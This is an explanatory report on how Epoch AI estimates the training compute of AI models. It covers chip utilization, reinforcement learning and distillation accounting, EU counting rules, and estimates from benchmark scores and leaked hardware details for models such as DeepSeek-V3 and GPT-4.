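A chip reaches its peak speed only while all its arithmetic units are busy. They often have to wait for numbers to arrive from memory, which has improved more slowly than processing speed. In a large cluster, they also wait for results from other chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that one training step for that model took 19.9 seconds. Chips sat idle for 2.1 of those seconds because the work from an earlier or later part of the model had not reached them.

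Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 require especially heavy communication between chips, because their experts sit on different chips and each token must be sent to the experts that process it. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* roughly estimates that, over the whole run, sending every token to its experts over the cluster's slower network would take more than 11 days in the forward pass alone. The results then have to be sent back, and the backward pass needs similar transfers. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by having the chips compute and communicate at the same time, and by limiting how widely it spread each token.

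Small models can reach higher utilization because they may fit on a single chip. In Epoch's own experiments with image networks on single chips, utilization ranged from 30 to 75 percent. Utilization also depends on skill and effort. Epoch's 2022 guide cites a subjective estimate of 10 percent for teams that do not try hard to optimize. Assuming the usual 30 percent for such a team would make the compute estimate three times too high.

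### Which utilization to assume

In 2022, Epoch recommended assuming 30 percent utilization for large language models and 40 percent for other networks. Its documentation now gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical range for large training runs, and Epoch picks a value by looking at similar models from the same period. If the true value is within that range, assuming 40 percent makes the estimate at most a third too high or a fifth too low, a much smaller error than using the wrong number format can cause.

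Reported figures mostly support the range. The first three in the table come from Epoch's 2022 guide, and the BLOOM figure comes from Cottier and colleagues. Meta and DeepSeek published their own figures.

| Model | Year | Reported utilization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 25% |
| GShard | 2020 | 39% |
| LaMDA | 2022 | 56.5% |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 39% or 44%, depending on how attention is counted |

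Epoch AI found no clear rise in utilization over time. It estimated growth of about 10 percent a year among the 22 frontier models with utilization data, but the uncertainty range included no growth. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since developers with efficient systems have more reason to publish their utilization.

Epoch's staff sometimes depart from the usual utilization range. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on the H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with slower connections between chips. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. These values are low because the model spends much of this stage generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. If a developer reports one total of chip-hours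 for both stages, applying a pretraining utilization to the whole total will overstate the compute.

### Model and hardware utilization

Developers use two definitions of utilization. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that training the model requires. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) and model FLOP utilization (MFU) differ when developers recalculate activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, to save memory. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the total compute from 6ND to 8ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a chip with an HFU of 40 percent has an MFU of 30 percent.

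Operation counting leaves out repeated work, so the hardware method should use MFU to give a comparable result. Using HFU would make the estimate for such a run a third too high. Epoch AI's 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* listed a single field for utilization. The database now has separate fields for MFU and HFU, with a note that MFU is the better measure, but few entries have a value for either.

Many training runs recalculate some steps but not all. For V3, DeepSeek recalculated only a few steps that take little compute, so its MFU and HFU should be close. If a developer reports "utilization" without defining it, the compute estimate could be off by up to a third.

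### Cross-checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough information to compare the two estimation methods. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining. From the first two numbers, operation counting gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chips ran for a total of 2.664 million hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 seconds. Each chip therefore averaged 3.43 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The H800's 16-bit peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies a utilization of about 35 percent, well within Epoch's usual range.

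DeepSeek's own figures are higher. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports 385 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, or 39 percent utilization, when it counts each token's comparisons only with earlier tokens, and 432 × 10^12, or 44 percent, when it counts comparisons with the whole text. The difference of 47 × 10^12 is half of all the comparisons, so the lower figure must include the other half. Subtracting that half leaves 338 × 10^12 for the rest of the model. The short formula 6ND, which omits these comparisons, gives 343 × 10^12, so the two methods agree within 2 percent when they count the same operations.

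The choice of peak speed is a bigger problem. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers but kept attention, the output layer and several other parts at higher precision. Against the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit one, utilization is only 17 percent. Someone who knew the chip-hours but not the model's size would have to assume a utilization, and the result would depend heavily on the peak they combined it with:

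| Peak speed used | Utilization implied by 6ND | Estimate at 30% | Estimate at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit: 9.89 × 10^14 | 35% | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit, PCIe version: 1.51 × 10^15 | 23% | 4.4 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit, SXM version: 1.98 × 10^15 | 17% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |

With the 16-bit peak, both estimates are within about 15 percent of the operation count. With the correct 8-bit peak, they are 1.7 and 2.3 times the count. Yet Epoch's procedure starts with the peak for the known format, which here is 8-bit. This does not distort V3's figure as long as Epoch can count operations, but it could distort the figure for an 8-bit model whose size is secret. An estimate for such a model needs either a lower assumed utilization or the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek measured its own utilization against the 16-bit peak, so its utilization should be multiplied by that peak.

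Epoch's staff have run into this difficulty themselves. Epoch AI calculated a utilization of 23 percent for V3 by assuming PCIe chips and the 8-bit peak, and argued that the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. DeepSeek later confirmed that it used SXM chips, so utilization looks even lower against the 8-bit peak but ordinary against the 16-bit peak. Denain and Wu combine the SXM chip's 16-bit peak with the PCIe chip's 8-bit peak, so in their analysis switching to 8-bit raises the peak by only 50 percent. This mismatch had little effect because only one model in their sample trained in 8-bit.

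The close match for V3 is also weaker evidence than it appears. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 gives exactly its reported total of 2.664 million. DeepSeek seems to have calculated the total from the training speed and the token count rather than taken it from a log of the run. If so, a mistake in the token count would change the chip-hours and the operation count by the same percentage, and the implied utilization would still be 35 percent. The comparison supports DeepSeek's claim about how fast its chips could train a model of this size, but it cannot confirm that they processed 14.8 trillion tokens.

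## Which parts of training the figure includes

The calculations for DeepSeek-V3 cover only its pretraining. Developers usually train a model further before release, and many start from an older model or use text generated by a larger one. Epoch AI's *Records* page defines training compute as the total for a model, "i.e. pretrain + finetune". The *Estimation* page adds that the total includes the compute for any pretrained base model the developer built on. If a university fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, the new model's entry should include Meta's 8 × 10^23 FLOP as well as the university's own compute.

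### The separate fields

*Records* also lists a field for fine-tuning compute, filled for 260 models, and another for the name of the base model, filled for 709. Epoch therefore has a fine-tuning figure for at most 37 percent of the models it identifies as built on another. By March 2026, Epoch's download also had a column for post-training compute, according to DataHub, a site that republishes open datasets. *Records* does not define this column, and Epoch's changelog, which ends in July 2025, does not mention it. DataHub's description of the column includes fine-tuning, so it may overlap with the fine-tuning field.

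Epoch AI's pages differ slightly on what the total contains. The *Estimation* page describes the total and then adds, "Finetuning compute is recorded in its associated column," which could mean that fine-tuning appears only there. But *Records* includes it in the total, and in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, Epoch AI describes its figures as an unweighted sum of pretraining and post-training compute. The total is therefore probably meant to include all training after pretraining. The notes for Llama 2 70B do not settle this, because both calculations in them use only pretraining data.

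Many other entries probably also cover only pretraining, since developers seldom publish enough to calculate the rest. When a developer states a total, Epoch enters it, and the developer decides which parts of training it includes. Anthropic announced in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Only a later social media post made clear that this included reinforcement learning, according to the forum comment *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

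The training time field covers every stage of the developer's own training but excludes the base model's training, which the compute total includes. Dividing compute by time for a fine-tuned model can therefore give an impossibly high speed.

### Why reinforcement learning needs its own formula

In pretraining, every token takes 6N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. Reinforcement learning adds a step because the model must first generate the text it learns from, usually several attempts at each problem.

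Writing a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOP. Training on it takes another 6N. Developers can discard some attempts before the second step. In DeepSeek's method, for example, only differences between the scores for the same problem affect the model, so a problem on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails contributes almost nothing. If the model trains once on a share *s* of what it writes, the compute is:

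C = (2 + 6*s*) × N × tokens written

Suppose a model has 10 billion active parameters and makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, at 5,000 tokens per attempt. It writes 80 billion tokens and trains once on a quarter of them. Leaving out attention and the scoring of answers, the compute is:

- writing: 2 × 10^10 × (80 × 10^9) = 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP
- training: 6 × 10^10 × (20 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

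The total is 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The short formula, 6ND, gives 1.2 × 10^21 if D is the number of tokens used for training, less than half the total. If D is the number of tokens written, it gives 4.8 × 10^21, 71 percent too high.

The hardware method is also hard to apply here, because chips use less of their peak speed when a model writes than when it trains. A model reads a training text all at once but writes one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token. Suppose the chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and reach 5 percent of it while writing and 40 percent while training. Writing then takes about 8,900 chip-hours and training about 830. Someone who knew only the total hours and assumed 40 percent for all of them would get 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the actual total. The true average is 8 percent, within the 5 to 20 percent that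 Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning.

### A real case: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI estimated the compute for the main stage, which produced an intermediate model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek's charts showed about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. The number of answers per step was unknown, so Epoch assumed it was the same as in DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each. Multiplying these figures gives a total of about 2 trillion tokens.

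Epoch used 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, but for different reasons than in the formula above. V3's attention mechanism needs an unusual amount of compute when the model generates text, which raises the compute for generation from 2 to 4 FLOP. The backward pass adds another 4, and Epoch assumed that training could reuse the forward pass from generation. Epoch estimated a total of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. Its largest source of uncertainty was the number of questions, which it said could easily be half as large.

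The estimate now looks far too high. *DeepSeek R1*, an online profile of the model, lists 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero and 147,000 for all of R1's additional training. Epoch's estimate implied about 500,000 hours for R1-Zero alone. To do 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 101,000 hours, each chip would have needed to average 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, well above its 16-bit peak and 85 percent of its 8-bit peak. With Denain and Wu's range of utilization and the 16-bit peak, the 101,000 hours correspond to 2 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of pretraining.

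The ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute varies widely between models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts reinforcement learning at under 1 percent of pretraining compute for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. An estimate that counts only pretraining would miss almost none of the total for Phi-4-reasoning but more than half of it for Composer 1.5.

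### Text from a larger model

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is generated by other models. Epoch excludes the compute used to generate this data from its total. The omission can be large because the model that generates the text (the teacher) tends to be larger than the model trained on it (the student). If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student, generating each token takes 20 FLOP per student parameter, while training the student on it takes 6. Generating the text therefore takes 3.3 times as much compute as training on it once, or 33 times as much if the developer discards nine of every ten samples.

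The effect of synthetic data on the total depends on how much of the training data is synthetic. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of the training text for its model phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25 percent as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Epoch considers phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Compute is harder to measure for other ways of using models to prepare data, such as running a model over a large collection of web pages to decide which to keep.

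### Distillation

In the form of distillation that Epoch discusses, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. A full count of the compute would include the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's calculation of those probabilities. Epoch's documentation has no explicit rule for distillation, but *Three issues* acknowledges that Epoch's own figures use the usual sum of pretraining and post-training compute, which it criticizes for covering only the student.

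Including the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher could change a figure more than any other choice about a single model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Adding BERT's training would make DistilBERT's total about 34 times larger. But Meta distilled both its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and adding Behemoth's training to each would count the same compute twice.

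Excluding the teacher's compute is less of a problem if the teacher has its own entry. But *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that trains a very large teacher, never releases it, and sells only a student small enough to avoid regulation. In that case, most of the compute behind the student might not appear in the database.

The frontier file that DataHub lists has a column for distillation and synthetic data compute, so Epoch apparently records some of this compute separately. *Records* does not define that column either.

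### Older checkpoints

When a developer continues training from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters, Epoch includes the compute that produced the checkpoint in the new model's total. It does this whether the developer describes the new training as fine-tuning or as more pretraining. For example, NVIDIA started from Llama 3.1 405B to make Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Training Llama 3.1 405B accounts for about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of Ultra's total, more than 250 times the estimate for NVIDIA's reinforcement learning.

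NVIDIA also trained the model on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, but Epoch's figure excludes the compute used to train R1. Epoch thus counts an earlier model's compute if the developer reused its parameters, but not if they reused only its output, even though both can pass on abilities that took a lot of compute to produce.

Simply adding up the figures for different models can also count reused training more than once. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, each model's total should include GPT-4o's pretraining, and a sum over OpenAI's models would count it several times. Denain and Wu avoid this by counting a shared base only once when they add up a company's training runs.

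### Abandoned runs and experiments

Epoch counts the final training run and leaves out the experiments that preceded it. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with everything three companies spent on compute for research and development, over slightly different periods of about a year each.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
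| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Taken literally, these shares mean total spending was four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The ratio in FLOP is probably smaller, because experiments use chips less efficiently. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40 percent of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

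Much of the compute used for experiments can't be assigned to one model, since an experiment may improve several later models or none. Counting it can still change how two models compare. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included.

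The documentation does not cover a final run that goes wrong partway. If a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats a week of training, the reported number of tokens may leave out the lost week while the chip-hours include it. The two estimation methods would then give different totals for the same run.

### How the European Commission counts

Developers covered by the EU's AI Act have to make the same choices when they calculate their own totals. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and list specific cases.

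| Use of compute | Epoch | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| Training of reused or merged parameters | Counted for base models; no rule for merging | Counted |
| Writing private synthetic data | Not counted | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Writing public synthetic data | Not counted | Need not count |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Need not count |
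| Training a separate model to score answers | Not counted | Need not count |
| Experiments that only teach the developers something | Not counted | Need not count |

The main difference is private synthetic data. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, a developer should count the compute for reinforcement learning attempts it discards, although the list does not mention them. Epoch's total would also include them if "post-training" covers the whole process, but Epoch's documentation gives no formula for this stage.

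The Commission exempts public data because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. But a developer could apparently reduce its official compute total by publishing a dataset it had generated, without changing the model.

The full list applies when a developer assesses whether a model belongs in the act's strictest category, "systemic risk". For models outside that category, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. This narrower definition seems to exclude compute used to generate synthetic data, and perhaps compute used to generate outputs during reinforcement learning. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

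### Whether to add the stages together

Epoch AI argues in *Three issues* that even a complete sum can mislead, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning currently improves a model more than a FLOP of pretraining. Its main example compares GPT-4o with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The additional training likely took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics test. Epoch believes that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if used for more pretraining.

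The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of training, because the tested version of o1 also reasoned at length before answering, which takes compute when people use the model rather than during training. In a second example, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning, which Epoch estimated used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If the reinforcement learning really used 2 percent or less, as the later chip-hours suggest, this example supports Epoch's argument more strongly than it did under Epoch's estimate.

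The advantage may not last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord attributes the large gains to reinforcement learning starting with very little compute, which developers could multiply many times at little cost. Using OpenAI's benchmark data, Ord finds that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute to answer questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since the models in that data.

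This dispute makes it hard to replace the sum with a weighted one. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's charts suggest each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings a roughly similar gain. If that holds, the tenth unit of compute adds much less than the first, so no single weight would suit both a small stage and a large one. The weight would also depend on the quality of the base model and the problems used to train it.

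An unweighted sum at least requires no such judgment. Epoch AI defends compute as a measure because developers can roughly plan it before training, auditors can check it afterward, and it can be compared between companies. Epoch AI also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets. A rough measure may be enough for a regulator deciding which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written before reasoning models appeared, calls training compute the most suitable metric currently available for this purpose. For newer models, the sum is more informative alongside a separate post-training figure, since two models with the same total can have very different abilities if one used 1 percent of it for reinforcement learning and the other used half.

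## Estimating models whose developers publish little

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the size of most of their leading models, or the chips and time used to train them, so Epoch AI has to rely on indirect evidence such as test scores, leaks and executives' remarks about cost. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. Only eight had a figure based on the model's size and training data or on a compute total from the developer.

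| Basis for the figure | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Developer's own total | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Test scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Chips and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-3 |
| Training cost | 2 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Comparison with another model | 3 | Claude Opus 4, Inflection-2.5 |
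| No figure | 8 | o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Epoch found some of these models by searching leaderboards for any that scored as well as models known to be above 10^25 FLOP. It named another 22 that were probably below that level but that it could not confidently rule out.

### From test scores to compute

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so a model's scores are evidence of its compute. Epoch calls the method based on this benchmark imputation. Epoch AI demonstrates it in a public notebook, *Compute Estimation from Benchmark Scores*. The steps are:

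1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. Include both the unknown model and models with known compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against compute to the models with known compute.
3. On each curve, find the compute at which the score equals the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.
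5. Check the method by hiding the compute of a known model and estimating it from the others.
6. Combine the result with any evidence about the developer's chips.

The curve is a sigmoid, which has the shape of a stretched S. Weak models score no better than guessing, stronger ones improve steadily, and the best level off near the maximum. With *x* as the base-10 logarithm of compute, a simple version is:

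score = g + (100 − g) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *m* is the midpoint of the rise and *k* is its steepness. Solving for *x* gives the imputed compute:

x = m + ln((score − g) / (100 − score)) / k

If a test has four answer choices per question, *g* is 25. With fitted values of *m* = 25 and *k* = 1, a score of 70 implies 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a score of 71 raises the estimate by 14 percent. Going from 95 to 96 raises it by 73 percent. A benchmark is therefore of little use for estimating the compute of models that score near the top of it.

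Even in the middle of the curve, a small difference in score changes the compute estimate a lot. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, the study behind the choice of sigmoids, predicted scores for models with up to ten times more compute than those used for the fit. The average error was 6 percentage points, which is good for a forecast of scores. But imputation estimates compute from scores. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that GPQA Diamond scores rise about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, an error of 6 points changes the compute estimate by a factor of about three.

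Using the median of many benchmarks reduces errors that affect only one of them, such as those caused by an unusually good mathematics score, but not errors that affect them all, such as those caused by an unusually efficient developer.

### The validation error

Epoch AI published the results of its check, in which it hid models one at a time and then the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Hidden model | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
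|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
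| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Epoch estimates that the average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The seven errors in the table also average 2.2, so Epoch's figure seems to come from these tests alone, which cover only six models.

All six come from developers that publish enough for a direct calculation, and none used more compute than Llama 3.1 405B. The method is mainly used for closed models from other companies, some of which are probably larger. Epoch's earlier study found that errors grow as a fitted curve is extended further beyond its data, so estimates for the largest closed models may be off by more than a factor of 2.2.

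### When the unknown model is more efficient

The curves show how much compute the reference models needed for a given score. If the unknown model needed only a third as much, the estimate will be three times too high. Better algorithms, cleaner data or distillation can cause this. For example, DistilBERT's imputed compute would be close to that of its teacher, BERT, and roughly 30 times too high.

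Efficiency also improves quickly, so the error from comparing a new model with older reference models can soon exceed the validation error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch and Google DeepMind, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, imputation would overestimate compute by a factor of 2.4 for a model released six months after the reference models and by a factor of 6 for one released a year after them.

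Some estimates are much higher. In the forum discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one commenter converts part of the analysis into a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The commenter thinks this overstates algorithmic progress but is a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, figure for cost at a fixed score. Imputation also starts from benchmark scores, so the higher rate may suit it better.

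Epoch mainly reduces this bias by restricting the reference set. When it estimated the leading models of 2024, it fitted a curve to the Llama 3 family and kept only models that scored at least as well for their compute as Llama 3 did, because it expected models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be more efficient than Llama 3. The restriction lowers the estimates but can't remove the bias entirely. If the most efficient models are closed, they can't be in the reference set, because their compute is unknown.

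The validation results only partly fit this account. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was far too high, as expected for an unusually efficient model. But with the Llama models hidden, the remaining reference models were at least as efficient as Llama 3, so all three Llama estimates should have been about right or too low. The estimate for the middle model was instead more than three times too high, so efficiency is evidently not the only large source of error.

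Epoch doesn't impute training compute for some models. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, and better algorithms would have made the estimate too high. Yet it did impute a figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. Epoch also excludes reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering.

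Epoch AI also tells researchers to leave imputed entries out of studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute. The compute figures in these entries are derived from benchmark scores, so including them would make the relation look tighter than it is. A field for the estimation method identifies the entries to remove, but in the copy of the data that DataHub described in March 2026, only the files for all models and for frontier models had this field. Anyone using the notable or large-scale file would have to look up the method in one of those two files.

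### Video and image models

Imputation doesn't work for image and video generators, which have no standard benchmarks. Epoch instead compares them with a model whose compute is known, based on which outputs people prefer. For video, the reference is Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Viewers preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and both companies had enough chips for a larger training run. Epoch therefore judged that both models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, but it gave no specific figure for either.

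This is weak evidence, because better training data could also have made the videos look better. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of a later version, Sora Turbo, at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a range with the threshold in the middle.

### Cost, spending and chip counts

Dividing a training cost by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, which can be converted to compute with the hardware method. Epoch AI gives a typical price of $2 an hour for an H100, which has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H800. At that price and 40 percent utilization, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

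Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI took this to mean between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and entered 3.4 × 10^25, which would cost just under $50 million at these prices. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described that model's cost in similar terms, which is consistent with the imputed figure but vague enough to fit half or twice as much compute.

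A company's total spending is much harder to use. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024. If all of it had gone into one run, the same conversion would give 2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times the total for Grok 4, but most of the money went to experiments and other models. The reports also relied on investor documents from September 2024, so the last quarter's spending was a projection.

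Epoch also estimates how many chips each company has. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts with the company's disclosure that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Under assumptions about the mix of chips, that capacity is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Estimating from spending gives a similar result. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at $2 an hour would rent about 910,000 H100s for the whole year. That number is between the totals for the start and end of the year.

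The evidence is thinner for other companies. The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal memo from OpenAI, a direct competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch also has to guess how much of Google's computing goes to Google DeepMind. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI aims to measure the compute each developer uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns.

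A company's chip count puts an upper limit on the size of its training runs, but the limit is usually too high to be useful. If OpenAI had trained one model on all 1.7 million H100 equivalents for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the run would have taken 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4's training. No company would do this, because companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch therefore needs evidence about which chips a company used for a particular model, and for how long.

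### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its size, data or hardware, but some information about its training leaked. Epoch AI used secondhand reports to roughly estimate the hardware and training duration, and from these it estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It gives this estimate as its example of a "Speculative" figure.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the slowdown in pretraining, gives the reported details. Leaked data analyzed by SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. With the middle of the range, 95 days, and a utilization of 33 percent, the hardware method reproduces Epoch's figure:

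25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the leak is accurate, the remaining uncertainty is modest. A run of 90 days at 30 percent utilization gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and 100 days at 50 percent gives 3.4 × 10^25.

Operation counting gives nearly the same answer. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, cites reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens:

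6 × (280 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

After considering several approaches, tmychow settles on 2.5 × 10^25. The match between the two methods would be strong evidence if the reports were independent, but the parameter and token counts probably came from the same leak as the chip count. In that case, the match shows only that the leaked numbers are consistent with each other.

Another developer, Inflection, reported that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which suggests a slightly higher total for GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, Inflection-2.5 would have used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI resolved the conflict by raising its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 1.0 × 10^25, but it could instead have raised its estimate for GPT-4 to 2.5 × 10^25. Inflection was also an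 outsider, however, and may have relied on the same leak.

An error in GPT-4's entry would also affect later work, because Epoch uses the model as a unit of measurement. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. If GPT-4 had taken 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the number would fall to 14.

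### GPT-4.5

For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, Epoch has two kinds of evidence that disagree. Epoch AI imputed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores, about three times its figure for GPT-4. When it later estimated the cost of the run, Epoch AI used the chips and the duration instead, because it had more evidence about them than about the model's compute. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run at 90 to 165 days, and did not convert these ranges to FLOP. At 40 percent utilization and the 16-bit peak, they give:

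- low end: 40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP
- high end: 100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The low end is almost twice the imputed figure, and the high end is nearly nine times it. An outside estimate falls within this range. *How to update if pre training is dead* calculates that 100,000 H100s running for three months would provide 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice that if OpenAI trained with 8-bit numbers.

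The chip evidence is also indirect, coming from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third party's estimate. Satellite images can show the size of a site but not what ran there, or whether every chip worked on the same model. Still, the imputed figure is probably too low. Imputation estimates the compute a typical reference model would have needed for the same scores, so it underestimates the compute used by a disappointing model. Many people considered GPT-4.5 a disappointment. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI seemed to regard it as worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

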